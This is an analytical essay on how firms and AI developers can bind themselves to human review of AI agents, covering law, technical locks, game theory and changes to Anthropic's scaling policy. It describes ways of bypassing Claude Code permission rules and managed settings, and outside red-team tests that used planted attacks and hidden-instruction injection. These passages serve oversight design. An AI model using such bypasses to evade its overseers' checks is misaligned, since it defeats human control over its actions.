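OpenAI has given a public official some of this power. Under a 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's commercial business. The memorandum explicitly lets the nonprofit's safety committee halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is more direct than the Trust's. However, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

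An attorney general won't sell OpenAI a waiver of its agreement, as a lender might, but could still grant one. One observer told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement should it hinder a stock market listing.

A deployer needs something much smaller. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that decides whether particular posts stay up, is a closer model for a panel that rules on disputed refunds. In the amended trust deed published by the Oversight Board (2023), Meta commits that its platforms "intend to follow" the panel's decisions on individual content. But Meta still writes the rules. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful speech, and the panel later criticized it for acting hastily. A firm that let a panel make the final decision on individual refund claims could similarly raise its $200 threshold to $2,000 without the panel's approval.

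### When a public promise becomes a legal one

Few deployers will set up a trust, but most publish statements about how they treat customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Under the policy the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The company need not have intended to mislead anyone.

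The FTC has used this rule since the late 1990s to enforce privacy policies. Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programs, promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting marketers this information, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children. A couple of months later it rewrote the policy to permit this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one.

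In its 2004 case against Gateway Learning, the FTC treated the company's original promise as deceptive, because it had become false, and the use of the new policy on information already collected as unfair. Gateway Learning had also promised to notify customers of changes to the policy and hadn't done so. It agreed to stop these practices and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

The same reasoning would apply to a refund firm that dropped human review but left its promise on the returns page. The firm could still change its promise for future customers. If it announced in June that a person would no longer review refunds on purchases made from July 1, nobody who bought in July could claim that it had deceived them. A shopper who bought in May has a better argument, since the promise may have influenced the purchase. Gateway Learning's case concerned data, so a court might not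 extend it to refunds, but if it did, the firm would have to keep reviewing claims on earlier purchases. With a 30-day return window, that would mean about 30 more days of review.

The threat of a penalty is also weak at first. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, although many state laws let them sue over deception. The FTC usually responds to a first offense with an order to stop, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. A firm that then breaks the order faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. If a court counted each unreviewed refund as a violation, the refund firm could owe over $500 million for one month. A court would be unlikely to impose that much, but a fraction of one percent of it would exceed the $30,000 saving.

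Deception law can discourage firms from making precise promises, because precise promises are easier to prove false. A cautious lawyer might replace "a person approves every refund above $200" with "our team oversees refunds". Shoppers would learn less, and the firm could drop most of its review without contradicting itself.

### What Meta's order protects

In 2012 the FTC settled charges that Facebook, now Meta, had deceived users about their privacy. In 2019 it accused the company of violating the resulting order and obtained a $5 billion penalty, equal to about 26 days of that year's revenue. A stricter order took effect in 2020 and lasts for 20 years.

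The new order requires Meta to review the privacy risks of each new or changed product before launch and to document the result. An outside assessor checks the privacy program, a committee of the board oversees it, and Mark Zuckerberg must personally certify compliance. On paper, the order is far stronger than anything a deployer would accept voluntarily, because an outsider can see the records, Meta can't amend the order alone, and the FTC has shown that it will seek billions of dollars.

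In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90% of Meta's product risk assessments, which employees had previously done. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, along with any conditions it had to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still review new or complicated issues. According to the documents, it was also considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. That October, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

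None of this clearly violates the order. It requires a review, a record and senior people who answer for the program, but it doesn't explicitly require a person to conduct each review. An automated questionnaire can produce a record for every product, perhaps more consistently than a tired employee would. If the FTC wanted human judgment on particular kinds of product, it needed to include that in the order.

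The 2019 order may have been right not to require a person to assess every minor change, since that would have forced Meta to keep an expensive process however well software came to perform. But anyone who took the order as a guarantee of human review was relying on the fact that nobody had another way to do the reviews in 2019.

### Laws that enforce a developer's own rules

Three states now require large AI developers to publish safety rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in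 damage, in a single incident.

SB 53 goes further than deception law, because a developer that says nothing about its safety practices can't deceive anyone about them, and SB 53 requires it to say something. The law also bans materially false statements about whether the developer is complying, and protects certain employees who report serious dangers. These employees may be the only people who can see a breach that leaves no public trace.

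The developer still writes most of its own rules and can change them. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification. This stops it from quietly dropping a promise, as many companies did with their emissions targets. But rivals and customers may still learn of a change only after it has taken effect. Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year delay before a change took effect.

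The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the maximum penalty equals about eight minutes of revenue. A proven violation would probably hurt the company more through lost trust than through fines. The fine alone wouldn't deter a developer that expected to gain a few months' lead over its rivals by skipping a test.

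New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and largely follows California's law. It also applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue and requires them to disclose changes to their frameworks. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

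Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check whether a developer follows its framework, rather than waiting for an accident or a whistleblower to reveal that it doesn't. But the audits don't stop a developer from loosening its framework and then following the looser version.

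The refund firm would be outside all three laws however large it grew, because it hasn't trained a frontier model. The same would be true of a hospital, a bank or a retailer with $50 billion in revenue that runs its business on someone else's agents. A developer's framework might cover the risk that a model helps build a biological weapon, but it won't set the amount above which a person must approve a refund.

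### Laws that do reach deployers

The EU AI Act requires deployers to ensure human oversight of AI systems, but only those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort job applications, judge individuals' creditworthiness, or set prices for life and health insurance. Under Article 14, the developer has to design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers also have to keep any system logs they control for at least six months.

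Article 14 of the Act mentions "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which can lead people to approve things by reflex. But the Act sets no caseload limit or minimum catch rate, and for most high-risk systems it doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A company could comply with one well-trained employee watching a dashboard, if that were adequate for the risk. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small firms. Large companies can therefore be fined more as they grow, which is an advantage over California's fixed $1 million.

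Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary refund agent probably won't count as high-risk even then.

California's SB 1120 is much narrower. Since January 2025, it has barred health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision. The software must also use the patient's individual circumstances, not solely group data.

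The insurer can still let software approve treatment. Review is therefore required when the patient's interests are at stake, whereas a dollar threshold for refunds mostly applies to payments that could cost the firm money. If the refund agent proposed refusing 1,500 of the 10,000 large claims, a rule like SB 1120 would require review of those 1,500, which would cost $6,000 a month instead of the $40,000 for reviewing all 10,000. The rule would also cover a refused $50 claim, which falls below the firm's own threshold. The firm might want to keep reviewing large payments to prevent fraud, but the rule wouldn't require it.

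A law can require a physician to decide each case, but it can't easily ensure that the physician considers it carefully. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used a system to reject claims in batches. Over two months, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and did not deny anyone care, since it reviewed claims after treatment. SB 1120 requires the decision maker to be competent and lets regulators inspect how insurers use the software, but it sets no minimum time for reviewing a case.

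These laws have gaps, but unlike private commitments, they also bind a firm's competitors, so neither refund firm would need to trust the other or find a customer willing to pay a premium.

### When the legislature gives way

But the legislature may face the same pressure as the firms. In June 2025, New York's lawmakers passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 percent. Also that December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

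For years, British data protection law, like the EU's, generally restricted significant decisions about people made entirely by machine. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the British rule, keeping the strictest limits only for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. In other cases, companies can automate the decision if they offer safeguards, including the chance to ask for a person to intervene. This moves human review from before the decision to after it, and limits it to people who ask.

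Europe had a practical reason for the postponement, since the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. But the delay also rewarded firms that had waited. A bank that hired and trained overseers for August 2026 will have paid for them for 16 months before the law requires its competitors to do the same. Firms that expect another delay will put off preparing, and their lack of preparation will then be a good reason to grant one. The same thing happens in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example, where people build houses expecting a dam and the government then builds one to protect them.

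## Making the threshold hard to change and easy to check

A firm can enforce its review threshold without waiting for a law by building it into software, so that an agent can't send a $300 refund until a person has approved it. How useful this is depends on who can remove the restriction and whether anyone outside the firm can check that it exists.

### Who can switch off the lock

Software teams usually keep the official version of their code on a protected "branch", and GitHub lets them require approvals before anyone merges a change into it. By default, these rules don't apply to a project's administrators. The checkbox "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" extends the rules to them (GitHub, 2022), though they can presumably uncheck it. A company can also set rules for the whole organization, which no one can edit from an individual project's settings.

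If GitHub's AI agent, Copilot, writes a change and asks a developer to review it, that developer's approval doesn't count toward the required number of approvals, so another reviewer has to approve it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. But in September 2026, Copilot's review tool became able to approve changes. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) notes that the feature is off by default, and that once a team turns it on, Copilot's approval counts toward the requirement. A team that requires one approval could then merge code that nobody except its author has read.

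In 2026, GitHub added two other settings that a firm under pressure could use to loosen review. One lets administrators allow automated jobs to run on Copilot's code without a person's approval. It is also off by default, and GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes skipping approval as faster but riskier. The other lets administrators name individual users who may bypass a project's rules, which GitHub (2026) says customers often requested.

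For payments, the simplest lock is a spending limit enforced by the payment system, which rejects any larger request from the agent. Stripe's refund rules are less strict, holding a large refund until someone approves it. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three tiers for agents: actions they can take alone, actions that also notify a person, and actions that need approval. A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers and can stop a payment before it happens. The refund firm might let its agent pay up to $50 alone and notify a supervisor of anything from $50 to $200. It would also need a rule for requests that nobody answers. AWS suggests passing them to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default.

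A company can apply Claude Code's "managed settings" to all its developers. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, these override anything a developer sets, with few exceptions. A company can use them to ban the mode that skips permission prompts and to make Claude Code ignore developers' own permission rules. The second measure would cancel the rules that half of users had written to let some commands run without a prompt.

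A company can also add "hard denials" to the automated check that now replaces most prompts. These are rules in ordinary English that block a matching action even if the user explicitly asks for it. A "soft" denial allows the action if the user specifically requests it or a developer has added an exception. Developers can't delete the company's entries, but Anthropic notes that a user can still leave the automated mode or run the command by hand. For a firmer block, Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule in the managed settings, which applies before the automated check and can't be overridden by users.

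The company's own administrators can weaken all of this. If they write their own list of hard denials and omit a marker that keeps the defaults, they discard Anthropic's built-in rule against sending data outside the company.

| Lock | Whom it stops | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| **GitHub approval rule** | Developers, and administrators if the firm chooses | The project's or organization's administrators |
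| **Payment limit or hold** | The agent and ordinary staff | The firm's account administrators |
| **AWS approval tiers** | The agent | Whoever manages the firm's cloud policies |
| **Claude Code managed settings** | Developers | The organization's "Owners", or whoever manages its computers |

Some of these controls can also be bypassed. A company can require a prompt before any command that begins with "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, but the rule misses the command if an option is typed between "git" and "push". Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings* describes settings delivered from its servers as "a client-side control, not a security boundary". On a computer that the company doesn't manage, a developer can bypass them by running an old version of Claude Code or connecting through another model provider.

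### Giving away a key

Everyone in the table's last column works for the firm. A developer who wants to skip review has to persuade an administrator, which is a real obstacle, but an executive who wants to drop review for the whole company only has to tell an administrator to do it. With Claude Code's server-managed settings, the change then reaches most running sessions within about an hour.

A compulsory delay can help even if the firm alone can change the threshold. Suppose the refund firm's software applies a looser threshold only a month after someone requests it. In June, the impatient managers from the earlier example would be deciding about July. Both the saving and the lost business would still be in the future, as they were in May, so the managers would keep the review. No penalty is necessary, because the managers can never loosen the threshold for an immediate saving. Requests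 to tighten review could still take effect at once.

The delay must also apply to any decision to remove it, or the managers will remove it first and then change the threshold. It is less effective against managers who are willing to wait so they can match a rival.

Requiring consent from someone outside the firm can stop even patient managers from changing the threshold. The best candidate is someone who would lose more from a lapse in review than the firm would pay for permission, such as a shop whose refunds the firm handles. An outsider may be slow to agree, or refuse, even when the agent has improved, so the arrangement should expire unless both sides renew it.

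Companies already buy products with restrictions they can't remove. Firms preserve records using a compliance mode in Amazon's S3 storage service, which prevents anyone at the firm, including the holder of its most powerful account, from deleting a locked file or shortening the lock. There is no well-known equivalent for an AI agent's review threshold. A vendor that offered one would have to address an easy workaround, since the refund firm could leave the lock in place and send its refunds through another payment company.

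### Commitments that others can't see clearly

If customers can't see that a firm has locked in its threshold, the commitment wins it no extra business, just as Schelling's house buyer gains nothing from a bet the seller doesn't know about. A fairly reliable report on the firm may not solve this problem. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

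Suppose the refund firm decides whether to keep its review. A shopper then reads an inspector's report that is right 99% of the time and chooses between an expensive item and a cheap one. The firm's profits below follow Bagwell's example, as set out in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016).

| | Shopper buys the expensive item | Shopper buys the cheap item |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm keeps review** | $5 | $3 |
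| **Firm drops review** | $6 | $4 |

The expensive item leaves the shopper $1 better off if the firm keeps its review and $1 worse off if the firm has dropped it. If the report were always right, the firm would keep its review and earn $5, since dropping it would earn only $4.

Now suppose the report is right 99% of the time and the shopper is certain that the firm keeps its review. The shopper will take a bad report for one of the inspector's rare mistakes and buy the expensive item anyway. But then the firm can drop its review and earn $6, so the shopper's certainty can't last. If neither side randomizes, the only stable outcome is that the firm drops its review, shoppers buy cheap items and the firm earns $4, just as if there were no inspector.

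Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. If the report is right 99% of the time and the firm keeps its review 99% of the time, a bad report is as likely to be true as false, so shoppers have reason to take it seriously. They buy the expensive item after every good report and after about half of the bad ones. The firm then averages $4.99, almost the full $5. If the report is right 90% of the time, the firm keeps its review 90% of the time and averages about $4.88. Turocy calculated that this kind of outcome persists as long as the report is right at least 75% of the time.

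Students who played a similar game behaved more as van Damme and Hurkens predicted. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) let 20 first movers commit when the other player would receive a false signal 1% of the time. Thirteen committed in the first round, and 19 did by the fifth. When the signal was false 10% of the time, the number who committed rose from 7 to 14. Second movers mostly believed the signal, and first movers learned they could rely on this.

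That is encouraging, but Huck and Müller told the second movers after every round what the first mover had really done. Shoppers rarely find out whether a person looked at a claim, so they may learn much more slowly which reports to trust.

If checking takes even a little effort, that can do as much damage as an unreliable report. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, this effort leaves fully rational players no better off than if they couldn't observe the commitment at all. A shopper who is sure that the firm reviews claims won't spend even a minute checking, and a firm that nobody checks can drop its review. Commitment regains its value if players are less than perfectly rational. The refund firm would still be wise to show shoppers the evidence at checkout, where reading it takes almost no effort.

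A secret contract has a similar weakness. Suppose the refund firm privately promises its refund manager a bonus for keeping review. Shoppers can't see the contract, so their purchases don't depend on it, and they can work out that the firm would save money by secretly telling the manager to drop review instead. *Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) shows that secret contracts can't serve as commitments if the firm and its manager have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that an ordinary contract can solve the firm's problems in managing its staff.

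Katz adds that these conditions typically don't hold. If the refund firm can't see how hard its manager works, it may tie the manager's pay to fraud losses. The manager then has a personal reason to keep review, even in a month when the owners would rather save money. Shoppers can guess that the contract contains such a term because the firm has its own reason to include it. But the term rewards the manager for stopping fraud and doesn't help shoppers with valid claims.

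### How long a cut can stay hidden

In the repeated game between the two refund firms, each keeps its review because the other would respond to a cut. If a cut stays hidden for *k* months, the firm that makes it earns 13 a month (in tens of thousands of dollars) for *k* months and 7 a month after that. With a monthly discount factor of *d*, this is worth

13(1 − *d*ᵏ)/(1 − *d*) + 7*d*ᵏ/(1 − *d*).

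Keeping review is worth 10/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both values by (1 − *d*) shows that keeping review is at least as good as cutting it when 10 ≥ 13 − 6*d*ᵏ, or *d*ᵏ ≥ 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, this holds if cuts stay hidden for six months (0.9⁶ is about 0.53) but not for seven (about 0.48).

The limit is shorter if faster agents make dropping review more profitable. If the firm that drops review alone earns 16 instead of 13, *d*ᵏ has to be at least two thirds.

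| Monthly discount factor | Longest safe delay if dropping review alone earns 13 | Longest safe delay if it earns 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 months | 1 month |
| 0.90 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 0.95 | 13 months | 7 months |
| 0.99 | 68 months | 40 months |

An annual report is therefore fast enough for a stable rivalry between patient firms, but too slow for managers who see a 10% chance each month that the rivalry will end. Quarterly reports would be fast enough for those managers if the temptation stayed at 13, but if it were 16, a quarterly report that took a month to prepare would arrive too late.

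### Agents with visible restrictions

An agent that deals directly with other agents could show them what it is unable to do. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model what happens when people can choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also cheat. In their model, everyone can see which kind the other side uses.

In the paper's numerical example, each side earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Some people are selfish, while others are "conditional cooperators", who value mutual cooperation at an extra 3 and will cooperate if they think the other side is likely to. Nobody can see which type a person is. Without restricted agents, cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. With restricted agents, any share above a sixth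 is enough, because a conditional cooperator who meets a restricted agent knows it will cooperate and does the same.

Selfish people can see the restriction too, and they cheat. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, the model implies that 60% of them choose the restricted agent. Not counting the extra value conditional cooperators place on cooperation, those with restricted agents earn 1.0 on average, those with unrestricted agents earn 1.4, and selfish people earn 1.8. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more gradually becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators then falls toward a sixth, and the use of restricted agents toward zero.

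This result is theoretical, and people's preferences may not follow profits so closely. Firms are more likely to follow profits, since unprofitable ones close. The model also helps explain why a firm might want a restriction with a hidden bypass. If the restriction occasionally fails but others still trust it, its users sometimes get to cheat, which makes the restriction more attractive to them. Poor visibility discourages people from choosing a restricted agent. If others can see which agent they face only half the time, conditional cooperators must make up more than a third of the population before anyone chooses the restricted agent.

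A right to refuse can protect the users of restricted agents. If people can walk away after seeing the other side's agent, one stable outcome is that everybody uses a restricted agent and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people go along with this because they would otherwise have no partners, and everyone earns 3. However, Ao and Wu find that other outcomes, in which selfish people still do better, are also stable, so the right helps only if enough people use it.

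A refund firm can't exclude its competitors, but an online marketplace could exclude sellers that don't use human review for large claims. It would need to identify those sellers, and current technical standards offer little help. The Agent2Agent protocol, for example, requires an agent to publish a card with details such as its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify the agent's restrictions.

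If two firms' programs could read each other, neither firm would have to bind itself alone. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, considers players who each submit a program to act for them. A program can compare its own text with the other player's, cooperate if the two are identical and defect if they aren't. If both refund firms submitted this program, both would keep review and earn 10. If one firm submitted anything else, its rival would drop review and it would earn at most 7. This arrangement works even if the firms play only once.

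Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such arrangements "very brittle". One extra space would make two otherwise identical programs fail to match. They study programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that programs that act the same are treated the same. Neither approach lets a firm check whether the program it has read is the one its rival uses, or whether the human reviewers are paying attention.

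### Proving that review takes place

A log is the easiest evidence to produce. AWS recommends recording who reviewed each decision, when and why. Anthropic can supply companies with records of changes to Claude Code's managed settings, including who made each change and the old and new values. If a firm shared such records, an outsider could use them to find the day it loosened its rules.

A firm that controls its own log can edit it, and a tamper-proof log only preserves what the firm wrote. Auditors can catch missing entries by comparing the log with someone else's records. If the payment company's records show 8,000 refunds above $200 in a month and the log shows 7,400 approvals, 600 went out without review. Refused claims leave no payment to compare, so the auditor would also need the shoppers' original requests. Even a complete log may show only that someone clicked a button, not whether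 they examined the claim.

Planted test cases reveal whether reviewers are paying attention, but a firm that knows the cases in advance can prepare for them. Anthropic partly addressed this by asking Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, to test Claude Code's automated check. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the improved check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

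Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its models with instructions hidden in material the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running with the automated check. The attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks than 720 different attempts would be. Both exercises tested software, but a refund firm could have an outsider test its human reviewers in the same way, with cases that neither the reviewers nor their managers had seen.

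In outside attestation, a third party confirms that a control is in place. Part of this is already automated. Kertos' *Ensure admins are subject to branch protection rules* describes a compliance check for whether a company's GitHub branch protection rules apply to its administrators, and links it to an access-control requirement. A customer can learn something from the result about who can skip review, but little about how well people review.

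| Evidence | What it can miss | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Logs** | Careless approvals, false entries, actions that went around the lock | AWS's recommended approval records and Anthropic's records of settings changes |
| **Planted cases** | Errors that nobody thought to plant, reviewers who had a warning | Apollo's and Trajectory Labs' tests of Claude Code |
| **Outside attestation** | Changes after the inspection, anything not on the checklist | Kertos's check of GitHub rules |

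Attestations can also go out of date even if the firm doesn't change the rule that the inspector checked. In early 2026, a customer who saw a certificate that every code change needs one approval could have concluded that somebody other than the author had to approve each change. Since September, Copilot's approval can satisfy the same rule. Inspectors now have to check whether the approver was a person, and repeat that check as vendors add features.

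Inspections also need to be unpredictable. If an inspector always visits in January, the refund firm can drop review in February and restore it in December. One unannounced visit each month, on a random day, would always expose a complete halt within two months. A firm that reviewed claims only on alternate days would have about a 2% chance of escaping detection over six visits.

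## AI developers' pledges and commitments that depend on rivals

Few deployers have publicly promised human review, so the closest real test of such promises comes from the companies that build AI models. Since 2023, many of them have published rules for when they would hold back a dangerous model. These pledges cover building and releasing models, so they are evidence about deployers' review rules only by analogy. In both cases a company writes its own rule, following it costs money, and a rival that doesn't follow a similar rule may gain. But AI developers face close scrutiny from journalists, lawmakers and their own staff, whereas a retailer could probably drop a promise about its refund department with much less criticism.

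### How Anthropic's pause pledge changed

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each with a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. If Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

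Anthropic's pledge had an escape clause from the start. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the pledge, in 2024, made the clause much easier to invoke. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or soon would, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

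| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| **1.0**, September 2023 | Pause if the safeguards aren't ready |
| **2.0**, October 2024 | Full testing every six months instead of three, and a broader escape clause |
| **2.1**, March 2025 | No more promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the one below |
| **2.2**, May 2025 | Sophisticated insiders no longer covered by the ASL-3 security standard |
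| **3.0**, February 2026 | No pause commitment, but regular risk reports and a list of public safety goals |
| **3.1 to 3.4**, April to July 2026 | More power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews, and fewer employees with access to unredacted risk reports |

Anthropic changed several rules around the time they began to cause trouble. Anthropic (2026) lists a few ways it fell short of the first version of its policy, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The second version doubled the interval between tests, and Anthropic defended the change by arguing that rushing makes tests worse. The company also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users tricking the model, and that a few employees who might steal it added little to the risk.

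On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy removed both the threshold and this requirement. Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model anyway, so it wasn't hiding the subject. All these changes may have been improvements, but a company that wanted to escape its own rules could have made the same changes at the same times.

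The rewrite left existing safeguards in place, and Anthropic still commits to ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. It now presents stricter measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, as recommendations for the whole industry. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

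The company's main reason is the same one that makes a refund firm reluctant to bind itself alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem in which careful developers pause, careless ones carry on, and the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace. Anthropic also argues, as a refund firm hardly could, that the public would lose too, because a careful developer that fell behind could no longer do useful safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. But any developer that considers itself careful can use this argument, and outsiders have no good way to check it.

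Anthropic (2026) also found its thresholds much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time a long laboratory trial had finished. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. A report by the research organization RAND called the strictest security level "currently not possible".

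The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A refund firm would face the same problem if it promised to restore human review, at $40,000 a month, whenever its agent's error rate rose above 2%. Its managers would have a financial incentive to measure the error rate in a way that kept it below 2%.

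Later events give this argument some support. In November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met its new threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The rewritten policy didn't require a pause after this announcement. But the company also had a legal duty to keep investors informed, so the lighter consequences may not be why it disclosed this.

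Critics say that Anthropic's staff presented the policy as binding. Some recall employees telling them repeatedly that it tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus, and that people should hold Anthropic to it. They feel that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on, in some cases to choose where to work. Anthropic replies that it always meant the policy to be a living document. Williams and Freund accept that the escape clause made the pause conditional, but say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

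Anthropic dropped the pause by rewriting its policy, which didn't require it to meet the escape clause's conditions. To use the clause, it would have had to identify a rival that was passing a threshold without proper safeguards, and then argue for regulation. An escape clause restrains a company only if amending the whole rule is harder than meeting the clause's conditions.

Williams and Freund, of the AI governance research center GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's rewritten policy but came to see it more favorably. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work. Still, they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They also value the new risk reports, which cover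 some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They think Anthropic could have made more promises without waiting for rivals, such as committing a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

Their most useful observation is about the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information about rivals, the two approaches could lead to the same decisions. With poor information they differ greatly. Suppose a refund firm gets clear evidence of what its rival is doing in only one month out of five:

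| Refund firm's rule | Months with review if the rival keeps its own | Months with review if the rival has dropped its own |
|---|---|---|
| **Review unless there is clear evidence that the rival has stopped** | 100% | 80% |
| **Review only with clear evidence that the rival does too** | 20% | 0% |

The first rule could leave the firm reviewing alone for months, at a cost of $20,000 a month. The second leaves shoppers without review most of the time, even when the rival is behaving well.

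### A soft commitment

The scaling policy does best on the first of the four tests, whether others can see a breach. Anthropic publishes every version with a list of changes, issues a risk report every three to six months, and commissions an outside check of its procedures about once a year. Everyone could see that Anthropic had removed the pause commitment. It is much harder to see whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic makes that judgment and decides which evidence to redact.

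The policy is weak on the other tests. Anthropic faces no fixed penalty for breaking it or dropping part of it. Some people lost trust in the company after the rewrite, but it still listed on the stock market nine months later. Anthropic can also amend the policy alone. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust, whose consent it doesn't need. Anthropic can publish the new version on the day it takes effect, so rivals and customers may get no warning.

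Nobody outside Anthropic has both the power and a strong reason to enforce the policy. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to stop them from raising safety concerns in public, but they can't block a release. State laws now penalize developers that break their published safety frameworks, but Anthropic complies with those laws through a separate document.

Anthropic's pledge was a soft commitment, in the terms that Bryan, Karlan and Nelson used for savers and smokers. Soft commitments can still change behavior. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it could do at a reasonable cost. The pledge did not hold when keeping it might have meant stopping while rivals continued, which is when a commitment is most useful.

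### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's version of the scaling policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has since April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

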